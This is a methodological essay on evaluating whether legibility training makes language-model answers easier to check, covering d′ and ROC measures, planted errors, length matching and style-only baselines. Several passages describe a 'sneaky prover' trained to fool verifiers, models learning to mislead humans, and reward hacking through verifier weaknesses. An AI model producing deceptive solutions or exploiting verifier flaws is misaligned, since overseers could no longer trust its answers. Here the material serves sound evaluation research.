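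Suppose a checker's impressions of wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and its impressions of right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the checker accepts 84% of right answers (H = 0.84) and 31% of wrong ones (F = 0.31), which gives a d′ of 1.5. If a confident tone lowers the threshold to 0, H rises to 0.98 and F to 0.50, and d′ rises to 2.0. The answers are no easier to tell apart, and d′ rises only because its formula assumes that the two standard deviations are equal.

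Accept-or-reject verdicts alone can't reveal this problem. The experimenter can instead ask checkers to rate each answer on a scale from "certainly wrong" to "certainly right". Each point on the scale is a possible threshold with its own H and F. Plotting H against F at every threshold gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the probability that a random right answer gets a higher rating than a random wrong one. In the example above, the area is 0.81 at either threshold. The area depends only on how the ratings rank the answers, so this works even if checkers overstate or understate their confidence.

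Another option is to show checkers a right and a wrong answer to the same problem side by side and ask which is right. Stanislaw and Todorov note that this task involves no acceptance threshold, so the proportion of correct choices measures discrimination directly, as long as checkers don't favour one position. The drawback is that users normally see only one answer. When two answers disagree at one line, checkers can see where to look, which makes the task easier than ordinary checking.

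Experimenters can also test whether their measure separates sensitivity from bias. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts came from a person or an AI after being told that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Changing the stated share should change the models' bias (c) but not their sensitivity (d′). Experimenters could run the same test in a legibility study by telling checkers that different shares of the answers are right. If d′ changed along with c, the equal-variance formula would be unreliable for those checkers.

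That test also matters for predicting performance in use. An experimenter who knows H and F can calculate accuracy for any share of right answers, but only if the checkers keep the same threshold. Checkers who know that half the answers in an experiment are wrong may be more suspicious than users who see one wrong answer in twenty.

### Comparing the same problems and similar errors

Even a perfect measure of discrimination depends on the problems and errors in the sample. Suppose a model makes 40 blatant mistakes and 20 subtle ones on a test, and checkers accept 10% of the blatant mistakes and 70% of the subtle ones. F, the share of wrong answers that checkers accept, is then 0.30. If further training removes 35 of the blatant mistakes and changes nothing else, F rises to 0.58, although no answer has become harder to check.

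Zhou and colleagues found that a verifier can be much worse at catching a strong model's errors than a weak model's. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Their case studies suggest this is because strong models carried an early mistake through consistently to the end, while weak models contradicted themselves.

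A fair comparison therefore uses the same problems for both models and equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each. Zhou and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each problem from each model and gave the verifiers eight of them, four right and four wrong where possible. They rated each problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models, which avoids relying on what one model finds hard.

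Errors also need to be graded by how hard they are to spot, since one problem can produce both a glaring contradiction and a subtle misreading. A separate group of checkers could look for each error in a version rewritten to a common format, and the experimenter could then compare F within each grade. If these checkers saw the original answers instead, an error that good layout had made obvious would count as easy, and the comparison would remove the benefit it was meant to measure.

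Matching problems in this way discards evidence, because getting both right and wrong answers from each model requires dropping every problem that either model always or never solves. The problems a model never solves include its persistent misunderstandings, where users most need a check. The problems it always solves may make up most of its ordinary work, and they show whether checkers needlessly reject routine right answers. Problems that a model almost always or almost never solves stay in the sample but distort it. For example, if a model is wrong once in 128 attempts, that answer is probably an unusual slip, yet a balanced sample gives it as much weight as a mistake the model makes half the time.

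Zhou and colleagues kept more problems by matching each rate separately. They calculated H on problems that every model had solved at least once, and F on problems that every model had failed at least once. Similarly, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* restricted one comparison to questions that both of its models got wrong. With separate matching, problems that models never solve still count toward F. But H then comes from an easier set of problems than F, so a d′ calculated from the two describes neither set, and reporting the two rates separately is safer.

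A study built on Kim and Lee's translator could keep every problem, because it would compare two versions of the same solution.

### Natural, deceptive and planted errors

A model's errors in ordinary use are the ones its users will face, so they give the best estimate of how often checking will fail. But they are poor evidence of why checking has improved, because the trained model and the control make different errors. They also become rarer as the model improves, so F is then estimated from a small and unusual sample.

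A verifier with a low F on natural errors can also have a weakness that further training would find. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, concludes that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model in training can find and reproduce it. If a verifier wrongly accepts 2% of answers, all because they end with the same phrase, a model rewarded for that verifier's approval could learn to use the phrase every time. The survey recommends testing verifiers on the trained model's outputs and on deliberate attempts to fool them.

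Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover makes such attempts, so its solutions test soundness much more severely than natural errors do. But results on these solutions are harder to compare between training rounds. The sneaky prover in a later round learned to fool a stronger verifier, so human accuracy could fall because the deception improved, even if the format had become easier to check. A fair comparison of formats would require training a deceptive model for each one with the same effort and information. Accuracy on wrong sneaky solutions is also just 1 − F, so without right solutions in a similar style, an experimenter can't tell whether contractors became worse at detecting flaws or more willing to accept everything.

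Planting an error in an otherwise correct answer gives the most control, because the clean and faulty versions can be nearly identical in length, layout and tone. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Critical or Compliant?* with model-written reasoning about moral situations shown in pictures. Each of 800 people read one piece of reasoning and reported whether it contained a factual or logical error.

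| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% |
| Important premise or step omitted | 39.4% |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% |
| Invented detail added | 66.3% |

The clean version is essential because it shows how often people report errors that aren't there. If "no error" counts as acceptance, these rates give a d′ of about 0.75 for omissions, 1.51 for contradictions and 1.44 for invented details. Omissions, the hardest of the three to detect, were also the most common error in the natural outputs of six models that Park and colleagues examined, so a test that planted only contradictions would make checking look easier than it is. The faulty library answer from Kim and Lee's translator also contained an omission, because it left out the final addition.

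Park and colleagues also found that a confident tone made people less likely to report errors, and attributed this to reduced scrutiny. Their model estimates one overall effect of tone across clean and faulty reasoning. This looks more like a shift in acceptance bias than a loss of discrimination. Evidence for a loss of discrimination would be a larger drop in error reports for faulty reasoning than for clean reasoning.

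Planted errors can be much easier to catch than natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. Where the checks relied on a model's judgement, the system withheld 70–90% of answers with planted errors. It withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced itself. It also withheld about a third to two-fifths of the unaltered correct answers, so on real mistakes it may have been only slightly better than withholding answers at random.

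Carelessly planted errors can be too easy to spot. If an experimenter changes "14 × 12 = 168" in the pencil problem to "14 × 12 = 158" and leaves the next line as "168 − 38 = 130", a reader can spot the mismatch without doing any multiplication. The database study avoided this by running each altered query and having the model rewrite its answer from the new results. In the pencil problem, the experimenter would carry 158 through every later line, which gives a final answer of 24.

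The severity and number of planted errors also matter. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted subtle, clear and blatant errors in scientific papers, spread them over three copies of each paper so that no copy had too many, and kept a clean copy to measure false positives. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 papers but did not measure false positives, so a reviewing system could have scored well by objecting to everything. The second paper suggests reweighting the results if some kinds of error turn out to be more common in real papers. Reweighting would correct the mix of error types, but planted omissions might still be easier to notice than natural ones.

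To test legibility training, an experimenter could take correct answers to the same problems from the model before and after training and plant the same mistake in both. If checkers reject the flawed later answers more often than the flawed earlier ones, without also rejecting more correct answers, the later format makes that mistake easier to catch. The comparison works only where both answers contain the relevant step. If a terse answer leaves out a multiplication, for example, the experimenter would have to change its final number instead. This is still a fair test of what the reader can see, but the two answers no longer contain the same error.

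### When only right answers become easier to confirm

Suppose training raises H from 0.70 to 0.90 and leaves F at 0.30. Balanced accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, and d′ rises from 1.05 to 1.81, but checkers reject no more of the wrong answers than before. Among 1,000 answers of which 800 are right, they now accept 720 right answers instead of 560, and still accept 60 wrong ones. This would save time for someone who keeps rechecking good work, but it wouldn't help someone who is mainly worried about the 60 mistakes.

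An easier set of problems can produce this pattern without any change in the writing. Zhou and colleagues' verifiers accepted more right answers when problems were easier, but difficulty had no clear effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. The verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, and on hard problems, 39.1% of their mistaken rejections contained an error in their own solution. If the trained model's sample has more easy problems than the control's, the acceptance rate for right answers (H) will rise and the rate for wrong answers (F) may stay the same, so the experimenter first has to compare the two models on the same problems.

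Even if the pattern survives that comparison, persuasion may still explain much of it. Suppose that checkers can't see the errors in 43% of wrong answers, so they accept those answers as often as right ones. The other 57% contain obvious errors, and checkers always reject them. When H is 0.70, F is 0.30. If a confident tone raises H to 0.90, F rises only to 0.39, because checkers still reject every answer with an obvious error. The usual formula then gives a d′ of 1.57, up from 1.05, although no answer has become easier to check. With 100 wrong answers in each condition, the difference between 0.30 and 0.39 would not be statistically significant, and a report might describe F as unchanged.

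Ratings would help here, because the area under the ROC curve would stay at about 0.79 if only the threshold had moved. Planting errors of middling severity would also help. The invented checkers either always catch an error or always miss it, so lowering their threshold barely raises F. With middling errors included, a confident tone should raise both H and F, while clearer steps should raise H and lower F, or at least keep F from rising. If H rises on the same problems, the area under the curve grows, and F stays flat at every grade of error, then the training has improved completeness and left soundness unchanged.

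## Length-matched comparisons

Two models that answer the same problems and make similar errors can still write answers of different lengths, and length alone can change how well people check them. A length-matched comparison tests whether anything besides length helps checkers by comparing the trained model's answers with equally long answers from a control. But matching on length can hide a real benefit, because training may make answers easier to check by making them shorter.

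### How length affects checking

Extra text helps when it shows a step that the checker would otherwise have to reconstruct, as the three-line pencil answer did, but hurts when it only adds material to search. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a study of model verifiers, notes that a longer solution has more places where a subtle error could occur and a longer chain of dependent steps to follow. Under a time limit, reading also leaves less time for checking. At 240 words a minute, a contractor with 45 seconds has 30 left to recompute the steps of a 60-word answer, but less than eight for a 150-word answer.

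Since these effects oppose each other, a middle length may work best. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern among 24 people who each judged 15 model-written answers to critical-thinking questions. Eight answers were right. In the other seven, the researchers had left the reasoning intact but planted a wrong conclusion. They split the answers, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into thirds by length. The first two columns below are derived from their estimates, and the third gives d′ (discrimination), calculated from the same estimates.

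| Length | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 75.5% | −0.12 |
| Medium | 81.1% | 45.8% | 0.99 |
| Long | 79.5% | 69.3% | 0.32 |

The pattern is only suggestive. There were only seven wrong answers, an average of two or three per length, and each question came with an answer of only one length, so the medium answers may have contained the errors that were easiest to spot.

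Models also check long text less well. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, collected 1,236 pieces of model reasoning and had annotators mark the faulty sections. Models that had to list every faulty section did markedly worse on reasoning of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on reasoning of 1,000 to 3,000. Models that scored one section at a time were less accurate overall, but their performance varied less with length, so some of the difficulty may come from judging the whole text at once. The longer reasoning may also have come from harder problems, and the models tested are now well over a year old.

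### A gap that comes entirely from length

Suppose checkers are 85% accurate on short answers and 70% accurate on long ones, whichever model wrote them (these figures are invented). The trained model writes short answers more often than the control.

| | Checkers' accuracy | Share of trained model's answers | Share of control's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 85% | 60% | 20% |
| Long answers | 70% | 40% | 80% |

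Checkers' overall accuracy is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 70 = 79% for the trained model and 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 70 = 73% for the control. The whole six-point gap arises because the trained model writes 40 more short answers per hundred, and checkers are 15 percentage points more accurate on short answers than on long ones. An experimenter who compares short answers with short ones and long answers with long ones will find no difference between the models.

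### Four ways to hold length fixed

The simplest method is to sort existing answers into length bands and compare the two models within each band. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Long Way to Go* for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to score higher on a reward model that predicts human preferences. They compared answers from before and after training in bands 20 tokens wide. Higher scores within bands accounted for 2% of the total gain on a set of web questions, 27% on conversations and 53% on technical questions, and longer answers accounted for the rest.

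Banding requires both models to have enough answers in each band. On the web questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, so few bands contained answers from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a model they had kept closer to its starting point, and the share within bands rose to 15%. Wider bands would contain more answers from both models, but also larger differences in length.

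Banding also assumes that answers in the same band come from similar problems, which is often false. *MolecularIQ* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, reports that its ten best models wrote much longer responses on problems they always failed than on problems they always solved. A band may therefore combine a wordy model's answers to its easiest problems with a terse model's answers to its hardest. Kirchner and colleagues sampled up to 2,560 solutions per problem from each round's helpful prover to test their verifiers. An experimenter could search pools of that size for solutions to the same problem that match in correctness and length, though the selected solutions might be unusual for the models that wrote them.

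Another method is to give both models the same length budget, as an instruction or a hard limit on tokens. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, used instructions to produce reference answers in five ranges, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000, and compared each tested answer with a reference from its own range. They used these comparisons to measure how much models gained from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

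| Model size (parameters) | Gain in win rate, ordinary references | Gain in win rate, length-matched references |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.73 points | 3.20 points |
| 13 billion | 6.47 points | 5.10 points |
| 70 billion | 8.33 points | 6.96 points |

Most of the gain remained after length matching, but the ranges were wide, so some of the remaining gain could still come from length. For example, the smallest model's average answer grew from 204 to 283 words, and both lengths fall in the 200–400 range.

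Comparing models under a length budget relies on each model being able to fit its usual content into the limit. A hard limit can cut answers off. Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-only model suddenly lost accuracy after 8,000 training steps because its solutions had grown to the maximum length. Telling a model to be brief avoids that problem, but the model may leave out steps that a checker needs. The comparison then partly measures how well each model works within the budget.

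A third option is to have an editor, human or model, trim the longer answers or pad the shorter ones. This should preserve each solution and its errors if the editor changes only length. But an editor may also correct a mistake or cut a necessary step, and missing steps are hard for both people and models to notice. Park and colleagues found that models flagged 30–68% of reasoning with an omission, compared with 70–94% of reasoning with a contradiction. Padding also puts the padded answers at a disadvantage, because the checker has to read the filler. Experimenters should send every answer through the editor, including those already the right length, and then check that the steps and final answers are intact. Even a careful editor will change some wording and layout.

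Regression adjustment leaves the answers alone and corrects for length statistically. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied it to a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model chooses between a tested model's answers and a baseline's on 805 instructions. They modelled the probability that the judge prefers the tested model as

logistic(M + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + I),

where the logistic function turns any number into a probability. M represents the difference between the models, I represents the difficulty of the instruction, Δ is the difference in answer length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so each additional word counts for less as the gap grows. Setting Δ to zero predicts the result for answers of equal length. When Dubois and colleagues asked one model for concise answers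 and then for detailed ones, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its adjusted win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

A study of checkability would need a different regression, because it has to separate discrimination from willingness to accept. One possibility is

log-odds of acceptance = β₀ + β₁T + β₂R + β₃TR + β₄L + β₅LR,

where T is 1 for the trained model and 0 for the control, R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is length. A positive β₁ means that, at a given length, checkers accept the trained model's wrong answers more readily. A positive β₃ means that right and wrong answers are further apart for the trained model than for the control. A purely persuasive change would raise β₁ and leave β₃ near zero, and a real gain in checkability would raise β₃.

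This regression assumes that the effect of length is linear on the log-odds scale, which can be wrong. Friedman and colleagues estimated that participants caught 25% of errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones, so a straight line fitted to all three would be nearly flat. If the control wrote short and long answers and the trained model wrote medium ones, the estimated effect of training would include the advantage of medium length.

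Regression can also give confident estimates for lengths at which one of the models has almost no answers. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set of answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but a simple length adjustment raised it to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. Limiting the size of the length effect reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

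### Evidence from preference judgements

Most of these methods come from research on which answers people or models prefer. Preference studies can show that length influences verdicts, but not whether it makes checkers better or worse at catching errors, since a judge who likes longer answers might still reject every wrong one.

The older studies found that length had a large influence. Singhal and colleagues trained models with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's about as often as they preferred answers from ordinary training (56% against 58% on web questions, and 64% against 63% on conversations). Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer answers, but these won only 48% and 52% of the time. Training towards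 a target length must therefore have changed something besides length. A legibility study could include a control model trained this way, with the legibility-trained model's average length as the target.

Results for newer judges conflict. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on pairs of answers from a standard benchmark. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every model. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) paired 50 answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long, which an unbiased judge should have rated as equal to the originals. The score below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

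| Judge | Preference for the longer version |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

All five judges also appear in the study by Norman and colleagues, with correlations near zero, so the disagreement can't be explained by differences between models and probably comes from the study designs. In naturally occurring pairs, the longer answer may be better or worse for other reasons, which can mask a preference for length. Soumik's design isolates length better, although it has few pairs and no judge from 2026. The same judges preferred complete answers to truncated ones at least 88% of the time, so even those that didn't prefer padded answers were not simply favouring short text. For the newest models, a near-zero correlation is weak evidence that padding has no effect.

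### When shorter answers are the benefit

In the invented example, the length-matched comparison found no difference between the trained model and the control. But suppose checkers do better on short answers because they have time to test every line. Training has then raised their accuracy from 73% to 79%, and someone who saw only the matched result would wrongly conclude that the training had failed.

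The two comparisons estimate different effects. Let Y(t, l) be the chance that a checker correctly judges an answer from model t with length l, where t is 1 for the trained model and 0 for the control. Let L(t) be the length that model t chooses. Averaging over the same problems,

- total effect = average of Y(1, L(1)) − Y(0, L(0));
- fixed-length effect at length l = average of Y(1, l) − Y(0, l).

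If length itself causes the difference in accuracy, the total effect in the example is six points and the fixed-length effect is zero at both lengths. The fixed-length effect can also vary with length, since clearer steps might help a great deal in a 300-word proof and hardly at all in a 30-word one. Subtracting one fixed-length effect from the total effect would then not give the part due to length. Because of this variation, a study should report the fixed-length effect at several lengths.

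Hu and colleagues had people compare a model's deliberately concise answers with reference answers. People preferred the concise answers 10.8% of the time against ordinary references and 29.6% of the time against length-matched ones. Hu and colleagues criticise the regression adjustment because its estimate, 35.2%, is far from 10.8%. But the adjustment is meant to estimate the effect at a fixed length, so the fairer comparison is with 29.6%, which is less than six percentage points from the estimate.

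Dubois and colleagues call length an undesirable mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects the verdict through length but shouldn't. That is reasonable when the judge rewards padding. But legibility training may achieve its intended effect partly by changing length, so removing length's influence measures only the part of the effect that doesn't come through length.

Matching on length can also give a wrong answer to that narrower question. Length depends on other things besides training, such as how hard the problem is, and the two groups of matched answers may differ in those other things. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half the problems are easy and half are hard, and that checkers are 90% accurate on easy problems and 60% accurate on hard ones, whatever the model or the length. The control writes short answers to easy problems and long answers to hard ones. The trained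 model does the same, except that it also writes short answers to half of the hard problems.

| | Control | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on short answers | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy on long answers | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy on all answers | 75% | 75% |

Training has made no difference to checking at any length, but it appears to have made short answers ten points worse. They appear worse because the trained model's short answers include hard problems and the control's do not. Comparing answers to the same problem would correct the error in this example, but length can also depend on things nobody recorded, such as whether the model found a neat method or took several wrong turns. Regression on length has the same weakness.

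Two studies show how hard it is to separate these causes afterwards. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that longer responses were more often wrong, but could not determine whether models wrote more on hard questions or whether the extra length introduced errors. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), each additional 100 words from an AI tutor was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding. But more confused students may have received longer replies, so shortening the replies might not have helped.

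Randomly assigning length avoids this selection problem. An experimenter could have an editor rewrite each model's answer to every problem in versions of about 60 and 150 words, then randomly choose which version each checker sees. The comparison at each length then includes every problem. The result still depends on the quality of the editing, so experimenters should also report the total effect, measured on the original answers.

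A study should report both effects and add two prompted versions of the control, one told to be brief and one told to show every step. If checkers also reach 79% with the brief control, a prompt can help them as much as the training did. If they reach only 75% even though the brief control writes as many short answers as the trained model, the training has probably taught the model something about which steps to keep. The "show every step" version matters most when training has made answers longer, because simply asking for more working might produce the same gain. Each version needs equal numbers of right and wrong answers to the same problems.

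The experimenter could also vary the time limit. If short answers help only because checkers run out of time on long ones, the total effect should shrink when checkers have three minutes instead of 45 seconds. If the effect stays the same, reading time is unlikely to be the main cause.

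## Style-only baselines

Answers of the same length can still differ in layout, step markers and tone. A style-only baseline controls for these differences with a model that writes like the legibility-trained model but was never rewarded for helping a checker find errors. If checkers do as well on the baseline's answers as on the trained model's, style is enough to explain the result. If they do better on the trained model's answers, something besides style is helping them.

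Models can pick up a style without the ability behind it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers, mostly collected from public sources. They measured how closely the models' answers resembled ChatGPT's, using the similarity between two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt as a rough ceiling.

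| Resemblance to ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA before imitation | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts from ChatGPT and a model fine-tuned to imitate it, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But imitation training lowered scores on a test of factual questions from 17 to 10 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 20 to 15 for a 13-billion-parameter model. ChatGPT scored 31. These models are old, and the workers judged overall quality rather than correctness. The experiment still shows that a fine-tuned model can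 closely copy another model's style and impress readers while being wrong more often.

### What the baseline must share and what it must lack

The baseline should match the trained model's layout (lists, headings, line breaks), step markers ("Step 1", "therefore"), tone and length. It should also receive a similar amount of training, measured in updates and in text processed, because any further training can change which problems a model solves and which mistakes it makes. Checkers should see equal numbers of right and wrong answers to the same problems from each model.

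The baseline must not be rewarded for helping a checker find errors, but an experimenter can introduce such a reward by accident. For example, if the experimenter generates five rewrites of each training answer and keeps the one that a grader finds clearest, the baseline learns from examples selected for something close to checkability, even though its reward doesn't involve a checker. The experimenter can avoid this by selecting rewrites for how closely they match the trained model's style, using a measure that ignores what the steps contain.

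### Fine-tuning on rewritten answers

The most direct way to build the baseline is to teach the starting model its own answers in the trained model's style:

1. Collect the starting model's answers to the training problems, keeping right and wrong ones in their natural proportions.
2. Give each answer to a rewriting model, along with samples of the legibility-trained model's answers to other problems.
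3. Instruct the rewriting model to change only layout, wording, tone and length.
4. Fine-tune the starting model on the rewritten answers.

Keeping only correct answers in step 1 would train the baseline for correctness as well as style. Using the trained model's own answers instead of rewritten ones would teach the baseline which steps that model states, and the comparison has to isolate that effect.

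*Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) used a similar procedure. The researchers gave a model reasoning written by Gemini and a sample of the model's own writing, and asked it to rewrite the reasoning in the sample's tone and sentence structure while keeping Gemini's logic and final answer. They cut long samples off at 500 characters, so those samples may show how an answer opens but not how it sets out later steps. They also had to reword the prompt for a second model that followed it poorly.

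In this method, the rewriting model may also correct a mistake or supply a multiplication that the original answer skipped. The baseline then learns to write more checkable answers, and the comparison understates what legibility training achieved. The rewriting prompts in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) include the sentence "Do not correct factual errors you encounter", but a model may not follow this instruction. In *RATE* (2024), Reber, Richardson and colleagues told GPT-4o to change only one attribute of a text, but it also corrected nearly all typos.

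Rewriting can also introduce errors into an answer. While building a training set, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, had models rephrase reference proofs of competition problems. Three language models then judged each result, and the researchers kept only the proofs on which all three agreed. Of the 7,219 rephrased proofs in the final set, 825 (11%) are labeled "incorrect". The share ranges from 4% for one set of problems to 38% for problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Some of these labels are wrong, since human auditors confirmed only 22 of the 27 "incorrect" verdicts they checked in the rephrased categories that passed the audit. Even so, many of the rephrased proofs contain new mistakes, which Yang and colleagues observe tend to be subtle and surrounded by long stretches of sound reasoning.

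An audit should list every claim and step in the answers before and after rewriting, then compare the lists. Comparing only the final answers would miss most of these changes. The library answer from Kim and Lee would pass, even though the rewrite dropped its last addition. The experimenter can also give the rewriting model answers with planted errors and count how many remain. If 15 of 100 disappear, the model is repairing answers, and its output is unsuitable for a style-only baseline until a better prompt or a filter stops the repairs.

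The audit should cover each kind of problem and each rewriting model separately, because a good average can hide poor results in one category. Yang and colleagues divided their data by problem source, generation method and model, then compared the automatic labels with human judgements on increasingly large samples from each category. Agreement had to reach 75%, then 80%, then 90%, and only 18 of the 30 categories passed. The same procedure could test whether rewriting preserved the steps and errors in the original answers.

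### Taking the style from unrelated tasks

An experimenter can avoid rewriting solutions altogether by teaching the style on tasks that have little reasoning to check, such as packing lists, invitations or descriptions of a room. The steps are:

1. Describe the trained model's style in detail, including its usual length and its opening and closing phrases.
2. Have people or a separate model write answers to the unrelated tasks in that style.
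3. Fine-tune the starting model on these answers.
4. Test it on the same mathematical problems as the legibility-trained model.

The legibility-trained model should not write the examples in step 2. If training has made its writing more checkable in general, its packing lists may include quantities and reasons that a reader can verify, and the baseline would learn to include them too.

The remaining problem with style-only baselines is that a model can learn habits of reasoning from how its examples are arranged. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 worked solutions altered in different ways, then measured its average accuracy on four mathematical benchmarks.

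| Training solutions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7% |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3% |
| All with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| All sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Reasoning steps in random order | 56.1% |
| Reasoning steps taken from other problems | 44.5% |

The model learned almost as much from solutions with wrong answers as from correct ones. Most of the 3.2-point difference comes from three problems in a 30-question contest. So an experimenter can't create a style-only baseline by corrupting the answers in mathematical examples, because the model would still learn how to work through a problem. Using examples from unrelated tasks reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. For example, a model trained on a recipe that describes how the mixture should look after each stage also learns to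 report intermediate results.

The baseline may also fail in the other direction, by using the new style for invitations but its old style for arithmetic. The audit should therefore measure the style of the baseline's answers to the test problems and count the intermediate results they state. If they state more than the starting model's answers did, the baseline has learned more than a style.

### Reinforcement learning with shuffled labels

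Neither kind of fine-tuning reproduces the reinforcement learning in legibility training, which could change a model's answers even if the verifier's scores were unrelated to correctness. To test for this, the experimenter repeats the whole prover-verifier game but shuffles the correctness labels used to train the verifier. The prover's reward rule stays the same and still uses the true labels, so the baseline has a comparable incentive to solve problems.

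Shuffled labels can still carry information about correctness if the experimenter shuffles them separately among helpful and sneaky solutions. In the earlier invented mixture, half the solutions are helpful (95% right) and half are sneaky (95% wrong). Shuffling within each group leaves 95% of the helpful solutions labelled "right" and 95% of the sneaky ones labelled "wrong". The chance that a label matches the truth is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, so the verifier can learn a good deal about correctness. Shuffling the labels across the whole pool lowers this chance to 50%. To check that the shuffling worked, the experimenter can give the finished verifier new pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same problems. It should pick the right one about half the time.

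Even rewards without any information about correctness can improve a model. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. The gains did not carry over to the Llama and OLMo2 models, and mostly disappeared on a newer contest. One explanation is that Qwen had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also reports that random rewards helped the base Qwen model but did little for Llama or made it worse.

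Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that accuracy also rose slightly on a cleaner test, and that the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. It suggests that the model may just have learned the expected answer format. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained a model with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came first. They argue that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the findings as conflicting because some experiments found no consistent gain.

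All of this work measured how well models solve problems, not how well anyone could check their solutions. It is still a reason to run the shuffled-label baseline on more than one family of models and on problems newer than their training data. It is also a reason to compare the shuffled-label model with both the starting model and the legibility-trained one. If the shuffled-label model's solutions also become easier to check, some of the apparent benefit of legibility training comes from reinforcement learning in general.

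A verifier trained on shuffled labels still gives similar scores to similar text, so the prover can learn which features score well and produce more of them. These might be long sentences or the word "clearly", and they won't necessarily match the legibility-trained model's style. The shuffled-label model is therefore a good control for the training process but often a poor one for style. An experimenter could add a reward for resembling the legibility-trained model's style, but would then have to make sure that this reward didn't also favour checkable steps.

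### Asking for the style in a prompt

The easiest baseline to build is the starting model with an instruction such as "Answer in three to five short numbered lines, use a neutral tone, and put the final answer on its own line." It takes an afternoon, but it can't control for the effects of further training, because the model has had none.

An instruction meant to change only style can easily change content too. "Show your working in numbered lines" requires intermediate results, so it doesn't belong in a style-only baseline. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) includes a more extreme example, a "stylistic" prompt that tells a model to reach a specific wrong answer, retract it, and then solve the problem correctly. That changes the reasoning steps a reader has to follow, so it isn't purely a change of style under the definition used here.

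The same paper describes two ways that imposing a style can fail. When its researchers limited their steering to 20 tokens, a model told to write terse notes soon returned to a standard numbered solution, with only traces of the requested style. Stronger steering maintained the style but could make answers less accurate. A prompted baseline needs checks for both problems, with the style measured near the end of each answer as well as at the start. Comparing a layout-only prompt with one that adds a request for intermediate results would show how much that request contributes.

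### Measuring whether the styles match

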